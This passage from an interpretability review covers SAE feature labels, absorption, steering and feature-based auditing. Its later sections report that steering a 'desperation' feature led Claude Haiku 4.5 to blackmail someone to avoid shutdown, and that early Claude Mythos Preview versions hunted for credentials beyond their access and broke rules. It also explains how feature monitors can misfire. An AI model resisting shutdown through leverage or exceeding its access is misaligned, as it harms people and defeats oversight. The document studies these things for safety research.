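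A made-up example in two dimensions shows how the concept can change with the corpus. Suppose the neuron measures only the first coordinate. In a corpus of news, the sentences farthest along the first axis are about elections and lie near (5, 8). In a corpus of reviews, they are about hotels and lie near (5, −8). Someone who studied only the news would label the neuron "elections", and someone who studied only the reviews would label it "hotels". The neuron's measurement is 5 for both groups, which differ only in the second coordinate.

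The same illusion arises for linear combinations of neurons. SAE features are also directions in activation space, so replacing neurons with SAE features doesn't remove the problem by itself. The remedy is to test a label on more than one dataset, for example by writing it from one corpus and scoring it on another. In the made-up example, the label "elections" would predict the neuron's activations well on news and fail completely on reviews.

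Explanations of image classifiers also depend on the dataset. Methods such as TCAV need a probe dataset, a collection of pictures that people have labeled with concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that different probe datasets led to very different explanations, and that an explanation might not hold outside the probe dataset it came from.

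This could happen with TCAV. If the "striped" pictures in one collection are mostly fabrics and those in another are mostly animals, the two sets can produce different concept vectors and different scores for zebras. TCAV's significance test wouldn't reveal the discrepancy, because it repeats the training with fresh random pictures but keeps the same striped ones. The probe dataset also limits which concepts can appear in an explanation. If it has no pictures of grass, no explanation based on it will include grass, even if the classifier relies on grass to recognize zebras.

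### What weaker activations respond to

Even with a broad corpus, a label based on top-activating examples describes only the feature's strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues tested how specific their features were by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the text on which each feature was active. The scale has four points:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to a distant part of the passage
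- 2: it is loosely related to the active text, or related to the text nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the active text

The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates more weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions, which is why such ratings need to cover the whole range of activation.

A feature can be weakly active far more often than it is strongly active. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens in a corpus. It is strongly active on 100 of them, and its label fits 98 of these. It is weakly active on the other 9,900, and the label fits 30% of these, or 2,970. Almost all of the 20 top-activating examples would fit the label, but the label fits only 3,068 of the 10,000 tokens, or 31%. Someone who traces a single output will also usually find the feature weakly active, since 99% of its activations are weak.

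In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated several of the tests done on Claude 3 Sonnet, this time on Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well. The researchers wrote sentences for each point of the four-point scale, and the feature's average and maximum activation both rose from one point to the next. The feature also responded to coffee in German and Japanese.

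Other features fitted their labels badly. A feature labeled for discussions of climate change was active on 96.67% of tokens, and one labeled for accountability in institutions was active on 93.88%. Nearly all text can't be about climate change, though the label may well describe the passages where that feature is strongest. Ronge and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers warned in 2023 that some polysemanticity might go unnoticed in low activations.

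Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and mostly tested short texts, so their results show that such features exist but not how common they are.

One way to include weaker activations is to sample examples from the whole range. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for inspecting SAE features and their labels. For each feature, the tool divides the activating examples into four groups by activation strength and takes five from each. This helps show what activates the feature besides the strongest examples. But every sampled example activates the feature, so the sample can't show where the feature should fire but doesn't.

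### Silence where the label predicts activity

One feature that Ronge and colleagues tested is labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee". It activates mainly on words that follow "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison" and "drank poison", and it doesn't activate on "coffee" by itself. The label is therefore too broad, because it covers "coffee" alone, and too narrow, because it leaves out "poison" in these phrases.

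The gap can also be a single word. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked three specialists to inspect features of Gemma-2-9B, an open model made by Google. One specialist compared feature 13143, which was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", with feature 13256, which was active only on "state". The first feature seemed to cover every word with that beginning except "state". Nothing looked wrong in its examples, and the label "references to 'state'" was accurate for the second feature, so the specialist could see the gap only by reading the two sets of examples side by side.

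Kim, Lee and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, because the boundary between the two features is arbitrary. The specialists found few cases. After a classifier extended their judgments to all 16,384 features, the totals were 57, 18 and 42. However, the tool shows a pair only if the cosine similarity of the two features' directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is above a threshold, 0.40 by default. If a general feature lost one of its words to a feature that points in a fairly different direction, the tool would never show the pair.

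### Why training produces absorption

These gaps probably come from how SAEs are trained. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show that an SAE can lower its training loss by switching off a general feature whenever a more specific one is active, which they call absorption.

Let $w_1$ be the model's direction for a parent concept, such as "starts with S", and $w_2$ its direction for a child concept, such as "the word short". Suppose $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors and each concept has strength 1 when present. The child never occurs without the parent, so the only possible nonzero activations are $w_1$ for the parent alone and $w_1 + w_2$ for both.

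The natural dictionary has one feature for each concept, with directions $d_1 = w_1$ and $d_2 = w_2$. If both concepts are present, both features fire at strength 1. The sparsity penalty is the sum of each activation times the length of its direction, so it is 1 + 1 = 2 (before multiplying by $\lambda$).

Another dictionary keeps $d_1 = w_1$ but sets $d_2 = w_1 + w_2$. Its encoder computes

$$f_1(x) = \text{ReLU}\big((w_1 - w_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad f_2(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x)$$

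For $x = w_1$, this gives $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 0$. For $x = w_1 + w_2$, it gives $f_1 = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $f_2 = 1$. The decoder reconstructs both inputs perfectly. When both concepts are present, only one feature is active, and the penalty is the length of $w_1 + w_2$, which is $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2}$.

| Concepts present | Active features, natural dictionary | Penalty | Active features, absorbing dictionary | Penalty |
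|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | parent | 1 | parent | 1 |
| Parent and child | parent and child | 2 | child | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary is never worse than the natural one, and its penalty is about 0.59 lower whenever the child is present. Training therefore favors it, however small $\lambda$ is. This makes the features harder to interpret, because the "parent" feature now means "starts with S, except for the word short".

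The argument depends on the child never occurring alone. If it did, the activation would be $w_2$, the absorbing dictionary would return $w_1 + w_2$, and the squared error would be 1. If the child often occurred alone, absorption would no longer lower the training loss.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with a simulation of four concepts in 50 dimensions. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's feature combined the directions of both concepts. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated concepts perfectly.

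### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model. They gave it prompts that state the first letters of a few words and then ask for the first letter of another. In one SAE, feature 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S". It detected such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). But it didn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead.

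They trained a linear probe to find out whether the model still represented the first letter. Like the classifier in TCAV, the probe separates two sets of activations and yields a direction for the concept. Here, one set comes from tokens that start with S and the other from tokens that don't. The probe has no sparsity penalty, so making an exception for "short" would not lower its loss.

The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on "short" it was active at about five times the main feature's strength, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature would have.

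The researchers ran two ablations to test whether this mattered for the answer, measuring the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. Ablating the "short" feature had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" feature and repeated the ablation, the effect was no longer significant, so the model's answer had depended on the part of the feature that pointed along "starts with S".

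Absorption can therefore mislead people who rely on either kind of explanation. Feature 6510 doesn't fire on "short", although its label, "starts with S", would lead a reader to expect it to. A single-input explanation in terms of SAE features would correctly describe which features were active, giving most of the credit to the "short" feature and none to feature 6510. But it might lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the model has memorized the spelling of "short" and uses no general representation of first letters. The probe and the second ablation show that the model has and uses the general direction.

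### Finding absorption with a probe

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a general test:

1. Train a probe for the concept, and find the SAE feature or features that track it best.
2. Collect the inputs that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those features fires.
3. On each of these inputs, estimate the ablation effect of every active feature.
4. Count the input as absorbed if one feature has a much larger effect than all the others and its direction has a cosine similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe's.

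The absorption rate is the number of absorbed inputs divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They think these rates are underestimates because the test excludes cases where several features share the absorption or the main feature fires only weakly.

The test works only if someone has already named the concept and collected labeled examples. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has moved information about the first letter to the position where the model gives its answer, so ablating features at the original word has little effect. The test includes ablation because a probe alone shows only that information is present.

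### How many missed inputs absorption explains

A feature's failure to fire on a token that fits its label isn't, by itself, evidence of absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied 36 SAEs of Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens. For each letter of the alphabet, they chose the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. Only 19% of the tokens these features missed were cases of absorption.

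Many of the other missed tokens were words whose first letter the model represents only weakly. For example, the features often missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber". Even among the 84 that the probe classified correctly and the "b" features missed, only one was absorbed. Some SAEs had no feature that properly represented the letter, so nothing fired in its place.

The share also depends on the type of SAE. The derivation above used a penalty on total activity, but a Top-K SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the K highest-scoring features on each token. Absorption still helps there, because it frees one of the K places for another feature. In the sparser Top-K SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, absorption accounted for 50–71% of the tokens that a letter's main features missed.

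Making the SAE less sparse reduces absorption but creates a different problem. Zhang and colleagues compared three Top-K SAEs with about 65,000 features each. They measured how often a letter's main feature fired when a more specific feature for that letter was active.

| Active features per token | Main feature fires when a specific one does | Letters for which the main feature fires on at least half of the tokens |
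|---|---|---|
| 40 | 41% | 0.3 |
| 160 | 91% | 1.0 |
| 640 | 99% | 8.9 |

At 640 active features per token, absorption has disappeared, but the main feature for one letter also responds to most words beginning with about eight other letters. Its F1 score for its own letter is 0.19, compared with 0.55 at 160 active features and 0.39 at 40. Even at 160, the best of the three settings, the main features are poor detectors. Chanin and colleagues likewise concluded that changing the size or sparsity of an SAE is unlikely to solve the problem.

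Absorption is also messier in trained SAEs than in the derivation. In one SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 test tokens that begin with S. Absorption explained 486 of these misses, and a single feature that responds to "st" anywhere in a token absorbed 306 of them. Only 56% of the tokens that activate this feature begin with S, and the rest include "estanding" and "RestController". The "st" feature therefore overlaps with "starts with S" but isn't a special case of it.

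Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, and none of them fired mainly where the main feature did. This partly follows from the definition, because an absorbing feature has to fire on inputs where the main feature doesn't. A more informative result is that, in the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that activated these features didn't begin with the letter. The derivation shows why absorption can lower the training loss, but most of the cases in these SAEs don't fit a strict hierarchy of concepts.

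### Telling the causes apart

When a feature's behavior doesn't match its label, the feature may be polysemantic or context-dependent, or the label may be poor. There is a separate test for each possibility.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependence | Keep the word and change the text around it | The activation changes with the surrounding text |
| Poor label | Write a new label and try it on new inputs | One simple description predicts both activity and silence |
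| Polysemanticity | Sample all activation strengths in several corpora | The feature fires on unrelated groups of inputs that no single description covers |

Ronge and colleagues tested three features for context dependence. The coffee feature fired on "coffee" even in the middle of scrambled letters, so it hardly depended on context. A second feature, labeled for coffee and its origins, fired on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa", as one would expect from its label. The drinks feature depended on context in a way that its label didn't suggest at all.

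The feature that gives their paper its title has a poor label. It is labeled "references to coffee", but it also fires on "coffin". "Words containing *coff*" describes both cases, so the feature is coherent rather than polysemantic, and the label is wrong. Steering supports the new description. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used words such as "casket" instead. Similarly, a feature labeled for Morocco also fires on "morsel" and "morals".

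Another of their features is labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", but it also fires on "exposure" in a passage about photography. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature combines several concepts or has a poor label. To help decide, a researcher could try "years of contact with asbestos" and "the shutter stayed open too long", which express the two meanings without the word "exposure". If the feature fires on both, it is probably polysemantic. If it fires only when the word is present, the word itself would be a better label.

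A balanced test set can make a new label look much better than it is. Suppose a label correctly matches 90% of the tokens that activate a feature and wrongly matches 5% of the others. If half of the test tokens activate the feature, the label's precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.025) = 0.95 and its F1 score is 0.92. If only 1% of tokens activate the feature, as might happen in ordinary text, the precision falls to 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495) = 0.15 and the F1 score to 0.26. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that a description of the feature for the letter B scored 0.93 on a held-out sample but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

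A researcher can easily rewrite a poor label, but fixing an incoherent feature may require a new SAE. The three specialists who used DECODE judged that about half of the features in their SAE had good labels. They judged that another 43–46% fired on inputs with no coherent pattern, and that only 5–9% had labels that missed a pattern.

These percentages are rough. Each specialist judged only about 100 features by hand, and the rest were labeled by a classifier that agreed poorly with a later reference set. In the hand-judged cases, the specialists attributed 61 to incoherent features and 20 to labels, which fits the same pattern. Automatic scores were a poor substitute for these judgments. A procedure that used only scores classified 58% of the incoherent features in the reference set as well-explained.

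The test for polysemanticity is the least conclusive, because it depends on which descriptions people try. Zhang and colleagues found that the feature for the letter B also fires on tokens such as "getBean" and "listBox". These are errors if the concept is "starts with B", but most of them fit "has a B near the start", which makes the feature look much more coherent. However, even the best simple descriptions of such features reached F1 scores of only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary. Either the features are incoherent in borderline cases, or they follow rules that nobody has found a short description for.

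## Features that share a label but act differently

A label can predict exactly when a feature fires without describing how the feature affects the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two numbers inside a model are equal on every real input, but the output depends only on the second. Across a corpus, the output rises by 1 whenever the first number rises by 1, so the first number looks like an excellent predictor. But raising the first number alone doesn't change the output.

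A larger corpus wouldn't help, because no input in it separates the two numbers. Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. If an intervention moves an activation in a direction along which activations never vary on natural inputs, no statistic of activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect without further assumptions about the model. Ablation and steering often do this, because they change one feature alone, while real text changes many together.

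They also give a real case in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the answer across many prompts selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so the 23rd had been suppressing the answer. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

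### Two features for "green"

The two "green" features that Goel and colleagues found look even more alike. Both are cross-layer transcoder features in the model's middle layers, and both activate most strongly on code about the color green. The output tokens they promote most are all related to green. Researchers find these tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step directly to a feature's direction, skipping the layers in between.

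Both features fire on the same token of the question about grass, where suppressing feature B changes the answer and suppressing feature A doesn't.

To explain the difference, the researchers looked at which later features each feeds. Feature A feeds features that predict the next digits of a hex code, the six-character format web pages use to specify colors. Feature B feeds features for naming colors in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green".

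If feature A is about green as a hex code, it should matter when the answer is a hex code. To test this, the researchers asked the model, "What is the hex value of green?" Suppressing feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This is good evidence for their reading of the connections, because they used it to predict a new result. They don't report what suppressing feature B does on this prompt, so feature B might matter there too.

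Changing feature A therefore changes the model's output on the hex prompt but not on the grass prompt, where the feature is only a detector. A researcher who ablated it on the grass prompt would be wrong to conclude that it has no causal role.

### Finding what a feature feeds

Goel and colleagues ranked the connections with a measure from Ameisen and colleagues, which starts from the model's fixed weights. A source feature $s$ writes to the residual stream at several layers, and a later target feature $t$ reads from it. The virtual weight between them is

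$$V_{st} = w_t \cdot \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}$$

where $d_{s,\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, the sum runs over the layers before $t$ reads, and $w_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The virtual weight is the same for every prompt. Multiplying it by the source's activation gives the source's direct contribution to the target on one prompt.

Millions of features share the residual stream, so two features can have a large virtual weight between them even if they never fire together. Such a connection, called interference, has no effect on real text. According to a later note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues saw interference in a feature for saying the name of a game, where many of the largest virtual weights led to features with no clear relation to games.

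Their remedy is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly the two features fire together. They call the result TWERA (target-weighted expected residual attribution):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and the target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a corpus. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation on it. Three made-up targets of the same source show how this changes the ranking.

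| Target | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation of the source | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires with the source | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes fires with the source | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fires when the source is very strong | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |

TWERA correctly removes the first connection. For the game feature, it brought many more interpretable connections to the top. But it also ranks the third target above the second, which has ten times the virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values, so the ranking depends heavily on which features fire together. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly and leaves out effects that pass through attention.

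TWERA is itself a corpus-wide summary. If a source feature contributes to a target feature only on a rare kind of prompt, and the target usually fires for other reasons, the connection will have a low TWERA even if it determines the answer on those rare prompts.

### Can downstream features predict steering?

Goel and colleagues then tested whether this information helps to pick out the feature that affects the model's answer. They collected 10 groups of three to five features with similar top-activating examples and output tokens. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. In one example, the prompt asks for the color of a sapphire, and the three features all look related to blue. Their connections suggest that the first is about naming the color blue, the second is about red, green and blue as a set, and the third is about colors in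 general. Only suppressing the first changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

For each group, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to change the answer. The researchers repeated this with the correct feature in every position of the list, twice each, so that a preference for features listed early would not affect the average. They then computed a normalized rank,

$$\frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

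which is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last.

| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and output tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The top-activating examples were little better than guessing, which would score 0.5 on average. Adding the output tokens hardly helped. Adding the downstream features helped more, but a score of 0.355 in a group of five still means an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing.

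The sample is also small. With four candidates, the normalized rank from a random guess has a standard deviation of about 0.37. If the repeated rankings of a group mostly agree, the sample is effectively ten results, whose average has a standard deviation of 0.37/√10, or about 0.12. The best score would then be only 1.2 standard deviations better than guessing. The researchers also chose groups in which the usual descriptions look alike, so the poor scores for those descriptions don't apply to features in general. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

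### The "desperation" features

The same problem arises when researchers audit a model for dangerous behavior. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested them in a blackmail scenario, where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The assistant could use the affair to prevent the shutdown. Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the scenario as a test and refuses to take part.

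Only one of the candidate features fed into features about feeling desperate and acting on it, while the others fed into features about discussing desperation. When the researchers added that one feature's direction, the model blackmailed the person. None of the other candidates had this effect, even though one had similar top-activating examples and output tokens.

A monitoring alarm attached to the wrong "desperation" feature could go off whenever someone writes about desperation and miss the state that leads to action. It is similarly unclear whether features with labels such as "transgressive action" in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview respond to text about such action or to the state that leads to it.

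The experiment shows that the feature can produce blackmail in a model that would otherwise refuse, but not that the feature would be the cause if the model blackmailed someone without steering. To test that, researchers would need to suppress the feature in runs where the unsteered model blackmails someone.

### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores that separate what a feature responds to from what it promotes. Both scores use the feature's 20 top-ranked tokens under the logit lens.

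For the input score, they collect sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the most activating token in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are among the 20. For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the feature. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

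$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unmodified model.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on "primary", which also tops its list of tokens. It has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no clear effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has "hair" at the top of its list, with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature at a suitable strength, the model wrote fluent sentences about hair.

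Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores, while features in the last third tended to show the reverse. The few features that scored high on both often promoted a word that commonly follows the one they detect. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

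The output score helps in choosing features for steering. Arad and colleagues tested it on AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text for whether it includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. They report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE results in the original AxBench paper. Much of that improvement comes from their choice of baseline. In their own runs, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07.

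The filter also makes the test easier. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so dropping a feature drops its concept, and the filtered average covers only concepts that have a good feature. Arad and colleagues also replace the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction when they steer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that such an edit removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect combines the steering with that removal.

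### Labels based on a feature's output

Researchers can label features by their effects instead of filtering them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual labels, which are based on activating examples, with two kinds based on outputs. One kind uses the tokens that rank highest and lowest under the logit lens. The other uses the tokens whose logits change most when the researchers amplify the feature on 32 random pieces of text. In each case, a language model turns the evidence into a short description.

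The researchers test every label in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. In the output test, the researchers generate text while amplifying the feature, and do the same for two random features. A judge model then reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

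These are the pass rates for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B:

| Evidence used for the label | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Activating examples | 56.6% | 49.2% |
| Logit-lens tokens | 50.1% | 56.5% |
| Tokens changed by amplification | 44.7% | 54.9% |
| All three | 66.6% | 64.9% |

Each kind of label did better on the side it describes, either the feature's inputs or its outputs, and combining the evidence improved results on both. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither description is complete, but together they suggest that the feature is for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

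The advantage of output-based labels on the output test varied between models. For the residual-stream features of Llama-3.1 8B, labels from activating examples passed 71.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for logit-lens labels and 72.0% for labels from amplification.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the example-based and logit-lens labels of 100 Gemma-2 features by hand, using only labels that passed both tests. They judged 41% of the pairs similar and 13% unrelated. In 23%, the two labels described different aspects of one role, and in another 23%, the logit-lens label was a more general version of the example-based label.

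Output-based labels can also help when a corpus has no activating examples. The researchers took 1,850 features that seemed "dead" because nothing in a reference corpus activated them. They used the tokens these features promote or suppress to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the residual stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features.

Output-based evidence closes only part of the gap. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1, the Gemma-2 labels score 0.24 on the output test when they come from activating examples and 0.47 when they come from all three sources. The test is also fairly easy, because the judge only has to tell the feature from two random ones. The label "green" might pass the test for both features that Goel and colleagues studied, since neither random alternative is likely to be about green. Logit-lens tokens couldn't separate those two features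 either, because the logit lens skips the later layers.

### Directions that detect a concept and suppress it

A direction that detects a concept well can make a model express that concept less when a researcher adds it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found this in the outputs of single attention heads, in three models and for five concepts, including refusal and truthfulness. They computed each head's steering vector in the usual way, as a difference of averages. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from others with an AUC of 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the more of it they added, the less likely the model was to choose wealth-seeking answers.

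An inverted vector moves the average the wrong way, whereas in the anti-steerable examples that Tan and colleagues studied, a vector moves some questions the wrong way. Torop and colleagues collected three inverted vectors for each of the 15 pairs of model and concept, 45 in total. Inversion therefore occurs in all three models, but because they searched for these vectors, their number doesn't indicate how often it occurs.

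They predict the sign without generating text by steering one head and looking at later heads that also detect the concept. If those heads respond as though the concept were less present, the vector is probably inverted. In a test on 90 vectors, half of them inverted, this rule classified 82% correctly. They then used it to correct a standard method that steers many heads at once, reversing the vectors that seemed inverted. Steering improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. These are attention-head vectors, not SAE features, but a feature label based on activating examples has the same weakness because it doesn't specify the sign of the feature's effect.

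### Choosing features by their effects

Single-input measurements have so far been a better guide to changing a model's behavior than corpus-wide detection scores. Guo and colleagues ablated features in four models and predicted the effects in two ways, with gradient-based attribution on the prompt itself and with a linear probe fitted across prompts. Among ablations that had an effect, attribution predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17–35%. However, the comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage because it reads only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens, and the researchers counted each such prediction as wrong.

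*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) found a similar division across 15 tasks and ten models. Activation-based directions were best at detecting a concept, while gradient-based directions were best at changing the model's output. SAE features, selected for how well they detected the concept, had the weakest effects of all the methods. Steering with them changed the probability of the target token by 5 percentage points on average, or 7.5 points when they were selected from activations just before the target token.

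Using more features doesn't reliably make up for a poor ranking. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that adding more top-ranked features didn't steadily improve steering with any selection method it tested. Past some point, features that helped little or not at all outweighed the useful ones.

Gradients describe only the effects of small changes. Guo and colleagues found that attribution still predicted the direction of nearly all steering effects when they moved the activation by an amount scaled to the feature's maximum. At five times that amount, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. At that strength, the only reliable way to learn what a feature does is to run the model and observe its output.

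## Conflicting readings in the audit of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used both kinds of explanation when it audited Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model that it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model in April, describes episodes in which early versions broke rules or took risks to finish a task. Anthropic believes such behavior is much rarer and milder in the final version. The researchers examined the early episodes with several tools, and in three cases the results conflicted with each other or with what the labels suggest.

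### From many transcripts to one

The audit started with transcripts from post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline used contrasting pairs of texts to find features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is graded). The researchers then monitored these features:

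1. They periodically sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation anywhere in each transcript.
2. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. The researchers discarded groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception or writing fiction.
4. They reviewed the most concerning groups by hand.

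The third step is necessary because a feature for deception may fire both when a model reads about deception and when it deceives. The "desperation" features have the same problem.

Using the maximum makes brief bursts of activity count, but it makes long transcripts more likely to raise false alarms. If a feature exceeds its threshold by chance on one token in 10,000, independently for each token, a transcript of 1,000 tokens has about a 10% chance of a false alarm (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one of 20,000 tokens has about an 86% chance.

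In one flagged transcript, the task required deleting files, but a bug had left the model without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired while the model considered emptying the files. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding a model for an action it represents as wrong might teach it to ignore other restrictions. That concern is justified only if the feature's label is accurate for this episode.

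### Putting an activation into words

The researchers then studied individual episodes with the SAE and with an activation verbalizer, a language model that takes the activation at one token and writes a short description of it. The verbalizer writes a new description for each activation, whereas an SAE feature's label is fixed. Anthropic made the verbalizer from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

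Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains how to train a verbalizer without correct descriptions to learn from, since nobody knows in advance what an activation means. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, describes the activation, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

This doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description of a conversation about travel might name the wrong city and still lead to nearly the same activation. Anthropic warns that verbalizers can confabulate, for example by inventing details of the context, and therefore gives more weight to concepts that recur across several tokens. But neighboring activations share much of their context, so a mistake on one token may well recur on the next. Three false mentions in a row could therefore be more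 common than the 1 in 8,000 expected if they occurred independently on 5% of tokens.

Even an accurate description shows only that the activation contains a concept, not that the concept affects the model's behavior.

### Amplifying a feature for unsafe code

In one episode, the model lacked the credentials it needed for a task and tried increasingly intrusive methods to find some. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" fired periodically, most strongly when the model proposed the most intrusive methods. The researchers steered with this feature while sampling new continuations of the transcript.

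Suppressing the feature reduced the search for credentials. The model didn't consider the risky approach and continued the task by ordinary means. But amplifying the feature also reduced the search, because the model often stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. This happened at strengths well below those that make the model's text incoherent. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the misbehavior more common, and stronger amplification made it less common as the model refused more often.

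Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the unsafe act and a negative judgment of it. A little more of the feature brings the act to mind, and a lot more triggers a refusal. These made-up numbers show how two such effects can produce a rise and then a fall:

| Steering | Model considers the act | Model refuses after considering it | Model carries out the act |
|---|---|---|---|
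| Suppressed | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| None | 50% | 10% | 45% |
| Moderately amplified | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Strongly amplified | 100% | 90% | 10% |

The same explanation can account for the credentials episode, where Anthropic reports no initial rise. The researchers chose that transcript because the model had already carried out the search. If the model considers the act every time without steering, amplification can't raise that rate and can only add refusals.

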